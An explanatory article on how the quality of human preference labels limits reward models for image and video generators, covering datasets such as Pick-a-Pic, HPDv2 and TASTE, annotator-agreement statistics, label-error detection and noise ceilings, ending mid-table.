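# Does the quality of human preference data limit the accuracy of reward models for image and video generators?

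## What does a reward model for an image generator learn, and what could limit it?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that makes pictures from a written prompt. It learns by imitating captioned pictures from the web, which leaves it with common faults, such as drawing a hand with six fingers or two boats when the prompt asked for one. Developers correct these faults with the help of a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score that should be higher for images people like better. They do the same for video generators, using reward models that score clips.

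A reward model learns what people like from their choices between images. If it ranks two new images the wrong way round, the cause may be those choices or the network trained on them. Developers will pay for better labels or a bigger model depending on which they think caused the error.

### From a prompt to a better generator

A person looks at two or more images that a generator made for the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The prompt, the images and the choice form one preference pair. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected such choices through a web app. The user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had paid annotators rank four to nine images per prompt from best to worst. This yields more pairs for the same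 effort, since a ranking of four images contains up to six pairs and a ranking of nine up to 36. But pairs from the same ranking are not independent, and one inattentive ranking can add a dozen wrong labels to the data.

Once a developer has trained the reward model on these pairs, the simplest way to use it is to have the generator make, say, 64 images and keep the one with the highest score. The developer can also use the score to train the generator, as Xu and colleagues did with a method called ReFL. A diffusion generator starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. ReFL stops this process at a random late step, predicts the finished image, scores the prediction, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. Human judges preferred the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the original in about 59% of comparisons on real users' prompts, though this result applies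 to the generators of 2023.

Training on a learned reward does not encourage a generator to preserve qualities that the labels leave out. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked labellers to mark about 27,000 images as good or bad based only on whether each image matched its prompt. The generator they trained on the resulting reward matched its prompts better but lost a little image quality.

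### How choices become scores

People supply choices, and the model has to produce scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all reward models for images use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that people prefer image A to image B depend only on the difference between their scores:

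$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the model gives A a score of 2.3 and B a score of 1.3, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that A wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A score of 2.3 means nothing by itself, because adding ten points to both scores would change none of these predictions.

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner:

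$$L = -\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$$

If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when the label is B. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Some papers write the loss as a divergence between the label and the predicted probabilities. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows algebraically that this is the same function for a pair with a clear winner. Kirstain and colleagues use the divergence form because it also allows ties. For a tie, the target is a probability of one half for each image, and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

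A reward model can learn from this loss even when people disagree. If 73 of 100 people choose A and 27 choose B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, where the predicted probability of choosing A equals the observed share. In general, the best gap is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share that prefers A. A model that recognises what many similar pairs have in common can learn the split from just one vote on each pair.

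If 90% of careful people would choose A from a pair and one label in ten is flipped at random, the same arithmetic gives A 82% of the labels and shrinks the best gap from 2.2 to 1.5. The model predicts A less confidently but still ranks it higher, as it would for any flip rate below one half. With unlimited data, then, random flips would not change the ranking. But real datasets are finite, and a flexible network can also fit the flipped labels.

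### Preference accuracy and its pitfalls

The usual measure of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs on which the model gives the labelled winner the higher score. Random guessing would get 50% on average. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 3.

The how a test scores ties affects the accuracy that random guessing earns. Kirstain and colleagues give a model half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie, but not both, and random guessing earns 56.8% under this rule. Their reward model, PickScore, reached 70.5% under the same rule. ImageReward's 65.1% comes from a test without half points, so the two models' scores cannot be compared directly.

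Even under one rule, a reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the test set. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, the same ImageReward model scores 65.1% on its own test set, 74.0% on one from a different team and 58.6% on a third. The sets differ in how hard the pairs are and how much people agreed on them, and both factors also determine how high any model could score.

### The datasets

Six datasets supply most of the evidence. The two already mentioned came from Xu and colleagues and from Kirstain and colleagues. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPDv2, which covers a wider range of generators. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators to judge aesthetics, detail and the match with the prompt separately, and to give an overall verdict. Ma and colleagues built HPDv3,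 which adds good photographs as an upper end of the quality range. The most recent dataset, HPDv3++, from *HPSv3++* (2026), consists of several images per prompt from one strong generator.

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs | Votes per pair | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB, by Xu and colleagues | Trained annotators from a contractor | 136,892 | One, with an inspector's check | Stable Diffusion, via the DiffusionDB collection |
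| Pick-a-Pic, by Kirstain and colleagues | Web-app users, on their own prompts | 583,747 for training, 500 for testing | One | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants |
| HPDv2, by Wu and colleagues | 57 contractors, checkers included | 798,090 choices | One in training, ten in testing | CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, photographs; five more generators in the test set only |
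| MHP, by Zhang and colleagues | A crowdsourced team of 198, inspectors included | 918,315 | Three, averaged | Six generators, among them Kolors and Stable Diffusion XL; three more in the test set only |
| HPDv3, by Ma and colleagues | Annotators who passed a screening test; Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 9 to 19; one for Midjourney pairs | Older generators plus FLUX.1 dev, Stable Diffusion 3, Infinity, Midjourney and others; photographs |
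| HPDv3++, from *HPSv3++* | Human annotators, then an automatic filter | About 212,000: 117,000 on aesthetics, 95,000 on following the text | Number not stated | Qwen-Image only |

HPDv2 contains 798,090 choices but fewer distinct pairs, because 153,000 of the choices are ten people's judgments of the same 15,300 test pairs. The paper's abstract also describes 433,760 pairs of images, but the body makes clear that these are single images. Pick-a-Pic has grown since its release. According to *FestDPO* (2026), *Pick-a-Pic v2* holds 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts.

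In HPDv2, each training label comes from one annotator, while ten annotators judged every test pair. A reward model trained on HPDv2 therefore learns from individual opinions, including their errors and quirks, but can be tested against something much closer to a group's average. HPDv3 has a milder version of this mismatch, since its Midjourney pairs are labeled by one user's choice and appear only in the training split. In ImageRewardDB and Pick-a-Pic, each label comes from one person's choice in both the training and test splits.

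### What could hold accuracy down

Random label errors are the most obvious possible limit on a reward model's accuracy. People click on the wrong image or look too briefly. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the fastest annotator judged a pair in under a second, while the slowest took 22 seconds. Kirstain and colleagues had to ban users who judged at an implausible pace. Such errors average out with more votes per pair.

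More votes do not resolve differences of taste. If careful people split 60 to 40 between an oil painting and a photograph, a thousand more votes will only measure that split more precisely. A single score per image can predict the majority's choice but will be wrong about everyone else's. The score leaves out who is choosing, which Pick-a-Pic records with anonymous identifiers. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these identifiers to select the 631 users with the most pairs, held out 50 pairs from each, and tested how well a reward fitted to one person predicts that person's unseen choices. Context can also be missing. Kirstain and colleagues point out that their users judged images against what they had in mind, which the prompt may have described only in part.

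Systematic bias is harder to notice, because the labels can agree with each other perfectly. It often starts with the instructions. Xu and colleagues told their annotators to put fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the prompt in most cases. The guideline for HPDv3 tells annotators to weigh fine detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how closely the image matches the text. A model that learns these priorities can do very well on test labels from the same annotators, but it may still work poorly for a user who wants exactly two boats. Held-out accuracy cannot expose this kind of error, because the test labels share the bias.

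Preference data can also have sound labels but poor coverage, leaving out part of what the reward model will encounter. Some gaps are in the prompts. Wu and colleagues found that about 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the same artist, Greg Rutkowski, and that over a third of the examples in Pick-a-Pic have a prompt that recurs more than 50 times. They also acknowledge that their own dataset neglects logos and graphic design. Coverage of judges can be narrow too, as 50 of their 57 contractors were in age groups up to 35. *HPSv3++* stresses the gap in generators. It argues that reward models trained on older generators' images misjudge the output of newer ones, and that training a generator on a reward shifts its output still further from the original data. The HPDv3++ dataset was built to address this, but its own coverage is narrow because Qwen-Image is its only source.

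A dataset can also be too small, even if it is clean, fair and broad. The number of pairs can overstate its size. HPDv2's 645,090 training pairs come from 107,515 rankings of four images, so the number of separate human judgements is closer to 107,515.

The last possible limit is the reward model's capacity, which depends on its parameter count, pretraining and architecture. PickScore and HPS v2, the reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on HPDv2, are built on CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. CLIP turns the prompt into one list of numbers and the image into another, and the score is the product of the two. A miscounted object or a bent finger can affect the score only if the image's list encodes it. Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model of about seven billion parameters that processes image and text together. But they shrank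 the training images to 448 by 448 pixels, so the model can't learn to detect flaws that disappear at that size, however accurate the labels are.

### The claim in two forms

"Data quality limits reward models" can mean two different things. The stronger claim is that, with the preference data that now exist, no larger or better pretrained reward model would reach a higher preference accuracy. One good experiment could refute this by training a small and a large model on the same preference pairs and finding that the large one is reliably more accurate on the same test.

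The weak form is that, at present, better data helps more than a bigger model does. This is much harder to settle, because "better" could mean cleaner labels, more labels or wider coverage. The comparison also requires deciding how much labelling is equivalent to how many extra parameters, and the answer may change with each generation of backbones. Measured accuracy can also mislead, because wrong labels in a test set lower it for every model, including a perfect one, while wrong labels in a training set harm only the models that learn from them.

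The results reported for new reward models rarely help to choose between the two explanations, because several factors change at once. Ma and colleagues attribute the limits of earlier reward models to narrow data, weak backbones and a loss that ignores inconsistent labels, and HPSv3 changes all three. *HPSv3++* reports a rise in accuracy from 76.9% to 86.7% on the HPDv3 test, but its reward model has new data, a new training procedure and a newer backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B. Measuring how much each factor contributes requires experiments that vary one and hold the others fixed.

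The limitations section of *ImageReward*, an early statement of the problem, identified both the data and the model as possible limits on accuracy. Xu and colleagues wanted a larger dataset, prompts from beyond DiffusionDB, and several annotators per prompt instead of one. They had also run into overfitting, and got their best accuracy by freezing 70% of the backbone's transformer layers, which suggests that 137,000 pairs were too few to train the full network well. But BLIP, which can combine image and text before scoring, had clearly beaten CLIP as the backbone in their tests, so they expected a stronger and larger backbone to bring further gains.

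## How are label errors and disagreement measured in image preference datasets?

When two people choose different images from the same pair, one may have made a mistake or their tastes may differ, and the labels look the same either way. Researchers can use the labels alone to measure how much annotators disagree, but they need extra information, such as a second answer from the same person, to estimate how much of the disagreement is error.

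Agreement is hard to compare across papers because they report it using half a dozen different measures. A figure of 60% can be respectable on one measure and worse than guessing on another.

### Agreement between individual annotators

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. For a panel, it is the average over every possible twosome. If k of n people choose image A from a pair, the raw agreement on that pair is

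$$\frac{k(k-1) + (n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

A vote of 8–2 gives 58/90, or 64%, which is lower than one might expect from such a lopsided result.

Wu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on 78.1% of pairs in the HPDv2 test split, but agreement varied greatly with the generators being compared. It was 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and only 61.6% for FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP, which are close in quality. For every pairing of the four best generators in the set (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2), it was between 62% and 66%. Agreement was similar, at 65.3%, in the ImageReward test set, where all the images come from Stable Diffusion. Adding poor images to a dataset therefore raises agreement, even if nobody labels more carefully.

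Agreement rates also depend on the number of possible answers. Two people who answer at random agree half the time on a two-way choice, but a third of the time if they can also choose a tie and use all three answers equally. On a rating scale, agreement also depends on whether scores that are close but not identical count. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had three annotators score each of 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. All three gave the same score about 25% of the time, and their scores were within one point of each other about 85% of the time.

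Three people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random, with equal probability, would match exactly on 4% of images and stay within one point on 23%. If they instead picked 3 on 40% of images, 2 and 4 on 20% each, and 1 and 5 on 10% each, these figures would rise to 8% and 41%. The 85% is well above chance, but it does not show that these annotators agreed more than Wu and colleagues' did.

Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for chance:

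$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two annotators gave each answer at their usual rates without looking at the images. $p_e$ is the sum, over all possible answers, of the product of the two annotators' rates for that answer. Suppose two people agree on 70% of pairs. If each chooses left half the time and right half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.40. If they can also choose a tie and each uses the three answers equally often, the same 70% agreement gives a $p_e$ of 0.33 and a kappa of 0.55.

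The same formula can compare a model with human labels. *UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 72.2% and a kappa of 0.45 for a system that compares street-view photos and chooses left, right or equal. These numbers imply a chance agreement of about 49%, close to the 50% expected for an evenly split two-way choice, which suggests that "equal" was rare.

Kappa also depends on how the researcher names the answers. Suppose two annotators compare an old generator with a new one, each prefers the new one on 90% of pairs, and they agree on 85%. If the answers are "old" and "new", $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.17. If the answers are "left" and "right" and the sides are random, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. Kappa is low with the first naming because the annotators rarely agree on which pairs are the exceptions. It is higher with the second because their shared preference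 for the new generator also counts as agreement beyond chance.

Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to panels in 1971:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the raw agreement within the panel, averaged over all items. $P_e$ is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all votes. If five people vote 4–1 for the left image on one pair and 4–1 for the right image on another, raw agreement is 60% on both, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.2. If the votes are instead 3–2 for the same images, raw agreement is 40% and kappa is −0.2.

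Both versions of kappa treat every disagreement as equally bad, which wastes information when the answers are scores. Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, lets the researcher choose a distance between answers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two annotators' scores for the same image, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two scores in the dataset. Suppose two annotators score four images on a scale of 1 to 4, and their scores are (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 4). If every mismatch counts as 1, alpha is 0.36. If the distance is the squared difference, small mismatches count less than large ones, and alpha is 0.82. Alpha also works when some items have more annotators than others.

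*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports both Fleiss' kappa and alpha for the same labels. Trained annotators looked at pictures that a model had edited according to an instruction, and scored each edit from 1 to 4 for how well it followed the instruction and for its visual quality. Kappa is 0.40 for following the instruction and 0.31 for visual quality, while alpha, which takes the order of the scores into account, is 0.67 and 0.60. Reporting alpha instead of kappa can therefore make a dataset's labels look much more consistent.

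The EditReward annotators agreed less about visual quality by both statistics. The paper interprets this as confirming that quality is inherently more subjective. However, annotators would also disagree more if the scoring guide were vaguer about quality, and neither statistic can rule out that explanation.

### Agreement on rankings and within panels

When annotators rank several images, Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It counts the pairs of images that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

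$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The rankings ABCD and ABDC agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. Without ties, the share of pairs ordered the same way is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.2 means that two people agree on only 60% of pairs.

Another common measure is the majority share, the fraction of a panel that voted for the more popular image. If k of R people choose image A, it is

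$$p_{\max} = \max\left(\frac{k}{R},\ 1 - \frac{k}{R}\right)$$

The majority share is always at least one half, and it tends to be higher in small panels. If everyone chose by coin flip, it would average 75% in a panel of three, 69% in a panel of five, 62% in a panel of ten and 59% in a panel of nineteen. A majority share of 65% is therefore below the chance average for five people but above it for ten.

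Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 59.9% for HPDv2 and 76.5% for their own HPDv3. They describe convergence as the agreement among annotators who judge pairs with the same prompt, but they give no formula. The HPDv2 figure cannot be raw agreement as Wu and colleagues measured it, because they found 78.1%. It also cannot be the average majority share, because even panels of ten annotators choosing at random would average 62%.

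HPDv3's figure of 76.5% is also odd, because Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold. Either the figure includes pairs that later failed the threshold, or convergence is a different measure from agreement. Even if they calculated both figures the same way, the gap would not prove that HPDv3's annotators were more careful. HPDv3 covers a wider range of image quality, and annotators agree more easily when two images differ widely in quality.

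Split-half agreement measures how stable the average verdict of a whole panel is. The researcher divides the panel at random into two halves, averages the scores within each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Since each half has only half the people, the Spearman–Brown formula then estimates the reliability of the full panel:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

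If the scores of any two annotators correlate at only 0.2, the averages of two groups of five will correlate at about 0.56, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.71 for the average of all ten. Individual labels can therefore be very noisy even when the average of ten is fairly dependable.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in HPDv2. One person agreed with another on 78.1% of pairs, and with the averaged ranking on 85.0%. For the ImageReward test set, they list 65.3% agreement between people and 53.9% agreement with the averaged ranking. People should agree with an average more often than with one other person, so the 53.9% is probably defined differently.

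### How much professional designers agree

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreement in an image preference dataset in unusual detail. Ten professional graphic designers with four to ten years of experience, divided into two panels of five, judged posters, logos, social media posts and similar work by four recent generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. Each designer read the prompt, saw two of the four designs at a time without knowing which generator had made them, and picked the left or the right one. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking of the four designs.

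One panel judged overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged overall preference and whether each design had the colours, layout and text specified in the prompt. Each of these nine criteria had its own 80 prompts.

For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues calculated the average tau across the ten pairs of people in each five-person panel, the majority's share of the vote on each of the six pairs of designs, and whether the majority votes formed a cycle. They then compared each result with what five people ranking the designs at random would produce.

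The average tau was positive but low for every criterion, ranging from 0.103 for colour harmony to 0.224 for correct text. At these values, two designers put 55% to 61% of pairs in the same order. Chance alone cannot explain this agreement, since random orderings would rarely give an average over 80 prompts more than 0.035 from zero.

Agreement depends partly on the question asked. Tau was 0.224 when designers judged whether the requested text was present, correctly spelled and true to the brief, but 0.119 when they judged the craft of the typography. Different panels answered these two questions, but agreement on overall preference was almost the same within each panel (0.163 and 0.159), so neither panel seems to have been more consistent in general.

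The designers' average majority share was between 0.723 and 0.767. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 0.625 for random voters, but 0.625 is the probability that five random voters split 3–2. The average majority share for random panels, calculated from the paper's own probabilities, is 0.6875. The designers' margin over this baseline is about half their margin over 0.625.

The votes show the same modest agreement. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. Random voters would be unanimous on 6%, split 4–1 on 31% and 3–2 on 63%.

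### Shared taste or opposed factions?

Designers might agree this little because they all share a weak preference for the same designs, or because they belong to groups with different tastes. Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by counting Condorcet cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Three people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce such a cycle, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

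If designers share one underlying ranking and differ only by random noise, majority votes tend to recover that ranking and cycles are rare. If they belong to several groups with unrelated tastes, their rankings can combine into a cycle, as in the example, and cycles become more common. When five people vote at random on four designs, 21.1% of prompts produce a cycle. In TASTE, the rates ranged from 6.2% to 15.0%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the designers do not form such groups, and that one reward model for everyone should work better than a mixture of models for different tastes.

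Eighty prompts per criterion is a small sample for this test. Random voting would produce about 17 cycles, and any count from roughly 10 to 24 would be consistent with chance. Only four of the nine criteria had fewer than 10. For overall preference, which matters most to a general reward model, each panel produced 12 cycles, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 24%. The evidence against random voting is much stronger when the nine criteria are pooled, with 84 cycles in 720 prompts where chance would give about 152.

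A low cycle rate in the pooled votes is evidence against many unrelated factions, but two opposed factions would also produce a low rate, because a cycle needs at least three different rankings. For example, if three designers rank the images ABCD and the other two rank them DCBA, the three win every vote and the majority order is ABCD.

Agreement between individual pairs of designers is better evidence. If the designers formed two camps, tau should be high within each camp and low between them. Zhu and colleagues instead report a single outlier in each panel. In the first panel, the same designer was in the pair that agreed least on all five criteria, and in the second, one designer was in that pair on three of four. Such an outlier may be careless or may have a taste that is common among designers outside the panel, and a panel of five is too small to tell which.

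### Sushi, films and images

Zhu and colleagues compared the designers' agreement with agreement in three other datasets, each reduced to five people ranking four items. The designers' average tau over all nine criteria was 0.152, compared with 0.144 for rankings of sushi, 0.216 for films and 0.302 for HPDv2.

For HPDv2, Zhu and colleagues used only the four best generators, because weak ones would have inflated agreement. Their tau of 0.302 is equivalent to 65% raw agreement. Wu and colleagues' figures for the same four generators also average 65%, well below the 78.1% for the full test set.

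Zhu and colleagues conclude that judging graphic design is closer to judging food or films than to judging the quality of photo-style images. But TASTE and HPDv2 differ in their annotators and generators as well as their subject. Professional designers judged outputs from 2025 and 2026 generators for TASTE, while contractors without art training judged outputs from 2022 generators for HPDv2. If recent generators are closer to each other in quality, annotators may now agree less about photo-style images too.

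Designers also disagree often in DesignPref, a dataset of 12,000 comparisons of user interfaces by 20 designers. Zhu and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.25 for the dataset. If the left and right designs each win about half the time, two designers pick the same design in about 62% of comparisons.

The table shows the reported figures next to what random answers would give. Where possible, it adds the raw agreement on pairs.

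| Dataset | Reported agreement | With random answers | Raw agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, all generators | 78.1% between two people | 50% | 78% |
| HPDv2, four best generators | Tau 0.302 | 0 | 65% |
| ImageReward test set | 65.3% between two people | 50% | 65% |
| TASTE | Tau 0.103 to 0.224 | 0 | 55% to 61% |
| DesignPref | Alpha 0.25 | 0 | About 62% |
| EditReward, following the instruction | Kappa 0.40, alpha 0.67 | 0 | Annotators gave scores |
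| EditReward, visual quality | Kappa 0.31, alpha 0.60 | 0 | Annotators gave scores |
| RichHF-18K, by Liang and colleagues | About 85% within one point | 23% if all scores are equally likely | Annotators gave scores |
| HPDv3 | 76.5% "convergence" | Unknown | Unknown |

### Telling errors from taste

The most direct way to find careless errors is to show people the same pair twice, some time apart and with the sides swapped. If a person has a stable preference and makes a slip with probability e each time, the two answers match with probability

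$$r = (1 - e)^2 + e^2$$

A person who makes the same choice on 90% of image pairs when shown them again mistakenly picks the image they like less about 5% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and this error rate would also agree on 90% of pairs. If two people agree on only 65%, these mistakes explain a small part of their disagreement, and the rest must come from differences in taste or in how they understood the task.

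This calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer and that their mistakes are independent. If someone overlooks a sixth finger both times, their matching answers will look reliable. People who find two images equally good may also give two different answers without making a mistake.

A person's choices can also contradict each other within one session, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhu and colleagues found no such contradictions in TASTE. The designers may have been very careful, in which case most of the disagreement between them would reflect differences in taste. Another possible explanation is that the interface skipped some of the pairs that could have exposed a contradiction, since designers made comparisons only until their ranking was settled.

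### Known answers and experts

Qualification tests screen out careless annotators before they start. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs and admitted only annotators who matched the artists on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, a careful person who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs has a 24% chance, and one who agrees on 80% has a 63% chance. The test therefore selects for both care and similar taste to the artists', and both will raise agreement among those who pass.

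Wu and colleagues screened applicants less strictly. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and checkers looked at whether each applicant's favourite was among the checkers' own top two. Applicants who did badly could still be hired if they explained their choices well, and 61% of all applicants were hired. Accepting explanations keeps more variety of taste in the data, but a good explanation doesn't guarantee careful work afterwards.

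Another option is to have experts relabel a sample and count how often they overrule the original label. This assumes that the experts are right and judge by the same standard as the people whose preferences the reward model is meant to predict. That assumption is often reasonable for matters of fact, such as whether a sign is spelled correctly, but doubtful for overall preference. Two designers in TASTE agreed on only 58% of pairs, so a different expert would have overruled different labels.

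Experts can disagree even on questions that sound factual. Zhu and colleagues also asked the designers to mark each image for hallucinations, meaning content that strayed from the prompt, as none, minor or major. Alpha was 0.141 in one panel and 0.165 in the other, slightly below the value of about 0.19 for the same designers' rankings. One designer marked 3% of images as having major hallucinations, while another marked 26%. For more than half of the images, the designers disagreed only about whether there was a minor hallucination or none. They may have noticed the same flaws but used different thresholds for calling them hallucinations, which would be neither a labeling error nor a difference in which image they prefer.

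### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several people label the same items, a statistical model can estimate how reliable each person is. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model in which every item has one true answer that nobody observes, and each annotator has their own probability of giving each answer, depending on which answer is true. The algorithm starts with the majority vote as an estimate of the true answers. It then estimates each annotator's error rates from those answers, uses the error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

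Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses image A and the others choose image B. If A and B are equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

A is therefore the true answer with a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote 2–1.

The model assumes that there is one true answer and that, given this answer, people make errors independently. The first assumption is weak for preferences. Someone with an unusual but consistent taste often disagrees with the majority, so the model will assign them a high error rate and give their votes less weight. This would probably happen to the outliers in TASTE, whether or not they were careless. Shared errors violate the second assumption. If most annotators prefer an image with glossy lighting and miss its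 deformed hand, the model will rate the one person who noticed the hand as unreliable.

The method also needs overlapping labels and a record of who gave them, but many image datasets lack one or the other. HPDv2's training split has no overlapping labels, and Zhu and colleagues note that the public version of ImageReward's data does not identify annotators.

### When a model disputes a label

When each pair has only one label, researchers can train a model on part of the data and look for labels in the rest to which the model gives a low probability. Confident learning is a systematic version of this, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues implemented in a tool called Cleanlab. It uses cross-validation to check each label with a model that was not trained on that label. For each possible answer, the method averages the probability that the model gives to that answer across the pairs labeled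 with it, and uses this average as the answer's threshold. If the threshold for "left" is 0.7 and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.85 on a pair labeled "right", the method flags the label as a likely error.

The original theory assumes that the chance of an error depends on the true answer, not on the particular item. Preference labels don't fit this assumption well, because people disagree far more about close pairs than about obvious ones. The method also relies on the model's predictions being more accurate than the labels they contradict.

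Cleanlab's flags are hard to interpret, as its results on five datasets for text models show. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that Cleanlab flagged 1.44% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. They treat these shares as estimates of the noise in each dataset.

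The form of the labels probably explains at least some of the 48% that Cleanlab flagged in HH-RLHF. If 48% of the labels in a two-way choice were wrong, the data would carry almost no information about what people prefer. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn a value for each response by itself. Their version of HH-RLHF has 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the public training set, which suggests that they split each pair into two separately labelled responses. A good answer that lost to a better one would then be labelled something like "rejected". A model that sees only this answer may reasonably predict "chosen", and Cleanlab may flag the label although nobody made a mistake. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, whose annotators rated each response individually, have far fewer flags.

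Even with intact pairs, the share of labels that a model flags would not measure the error rate. A reward model that cannot count fingers will flag correct labels from people who can. One trained mostly on photographs may flag every vote for a flat, minimalist poster. Where tastes differ, even a model that always predicts the majority's choice will contradict the minority's labels. A developer who counted all these cases as label errors would mistake the model's weaknesses and differences in taste for faults in the data.

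Ma and colleagues applied a similar idea to images. They trained a filtering model on a hand-picked set of high-quality pairs, used it to select pairs from HPDv2, and drew 250,000 of the selected pairs at random to train HPSv3. Because they chose only a sample of the pairs that passed, the 250,000 figure can't be used to estimate how many HPDv2 labels are wrong. The filter also learned from labels that Ma and colleagues preferred, so it could reject labels that reflect unusual tastes as well as mistaken ones.

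To turn flags into an error rate, people have to check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged labels. Suppose a model flags 20% of a dataset, and the original annotators, shown the sampled pairs again without their old answers, firmly reverse 40% of the flagged labels and 3% of the rest. The estimated error rate is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 10%, which is half the share of labels flagged. Asking the original annotators matters because a new person who reversed a label might only have different taste.

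## How accurate could a perfect reward model be when people disagree?

Suppose 65% of people prefer image A to image B, and the test label for this pair is one person's choice. A perfect reward model gives A the higher score, but there is a 35% chance that the label is B and the model is marked wrong. A test set's noise ceiling is the highest preference accuracy that any model could reach on it. It depends on how much people disagree about the pairs and how many people voted on each one.

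### One vote per pair

Let p be the share of people who prefer A. A model that ranks A higher matches one randomly chosen person's vote with probability p, and a model that ranks B higher matches it with probability 1 − p. The better of the two is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The ceiling for a test set of N pairs is the average:

$$C_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(p_i,\ 1 - p_i)$$

If people split 90–10 on half of the pairs and 60–40 on the other half, a perfect reward model can be at most 75% accurate. Removing the 90–10 pairs lowers that ceiling to 60%. Two test sets can therefore have very different ceilings even if the same people labelled both with equal care.

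A model that imitated the split by randomly ranking A higher 65% of the time would score below this ceiling. It would match a voter with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, which is also how often two randomly chosen people agree on this pair.

The ceiling applies only to a model without information about who is judging. If a 60–40 split comes from two groups with fixed tastes, a model with one score per image can match at most 60% of votes. A model that also learns from each person's past choices, like the personal rewards in *Personalize at Test Time*, could match all of them, or 95% if people click the wrong image one time in twenty. For a model with one score per image, differences in taste and careless clicks lower the ceiling in the same way.

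### Several votes per pair

Researchers can raise the ceiling by asking several people and using the majority's choice as the test label. If n people vote, n is odd and p is at least one half, the majority chooses A with probability

$$C_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three voters and p = 0.65, A wins 3–0 with probability 0.27 and 2–1 with probability 0.44, so a perfect model matches the label about 72% of the time. The table shows the maximum accuracy for other splits and panel sizes, and how often two people agree.

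| Share preferring A | Two people agree | Ceiling, one vote | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
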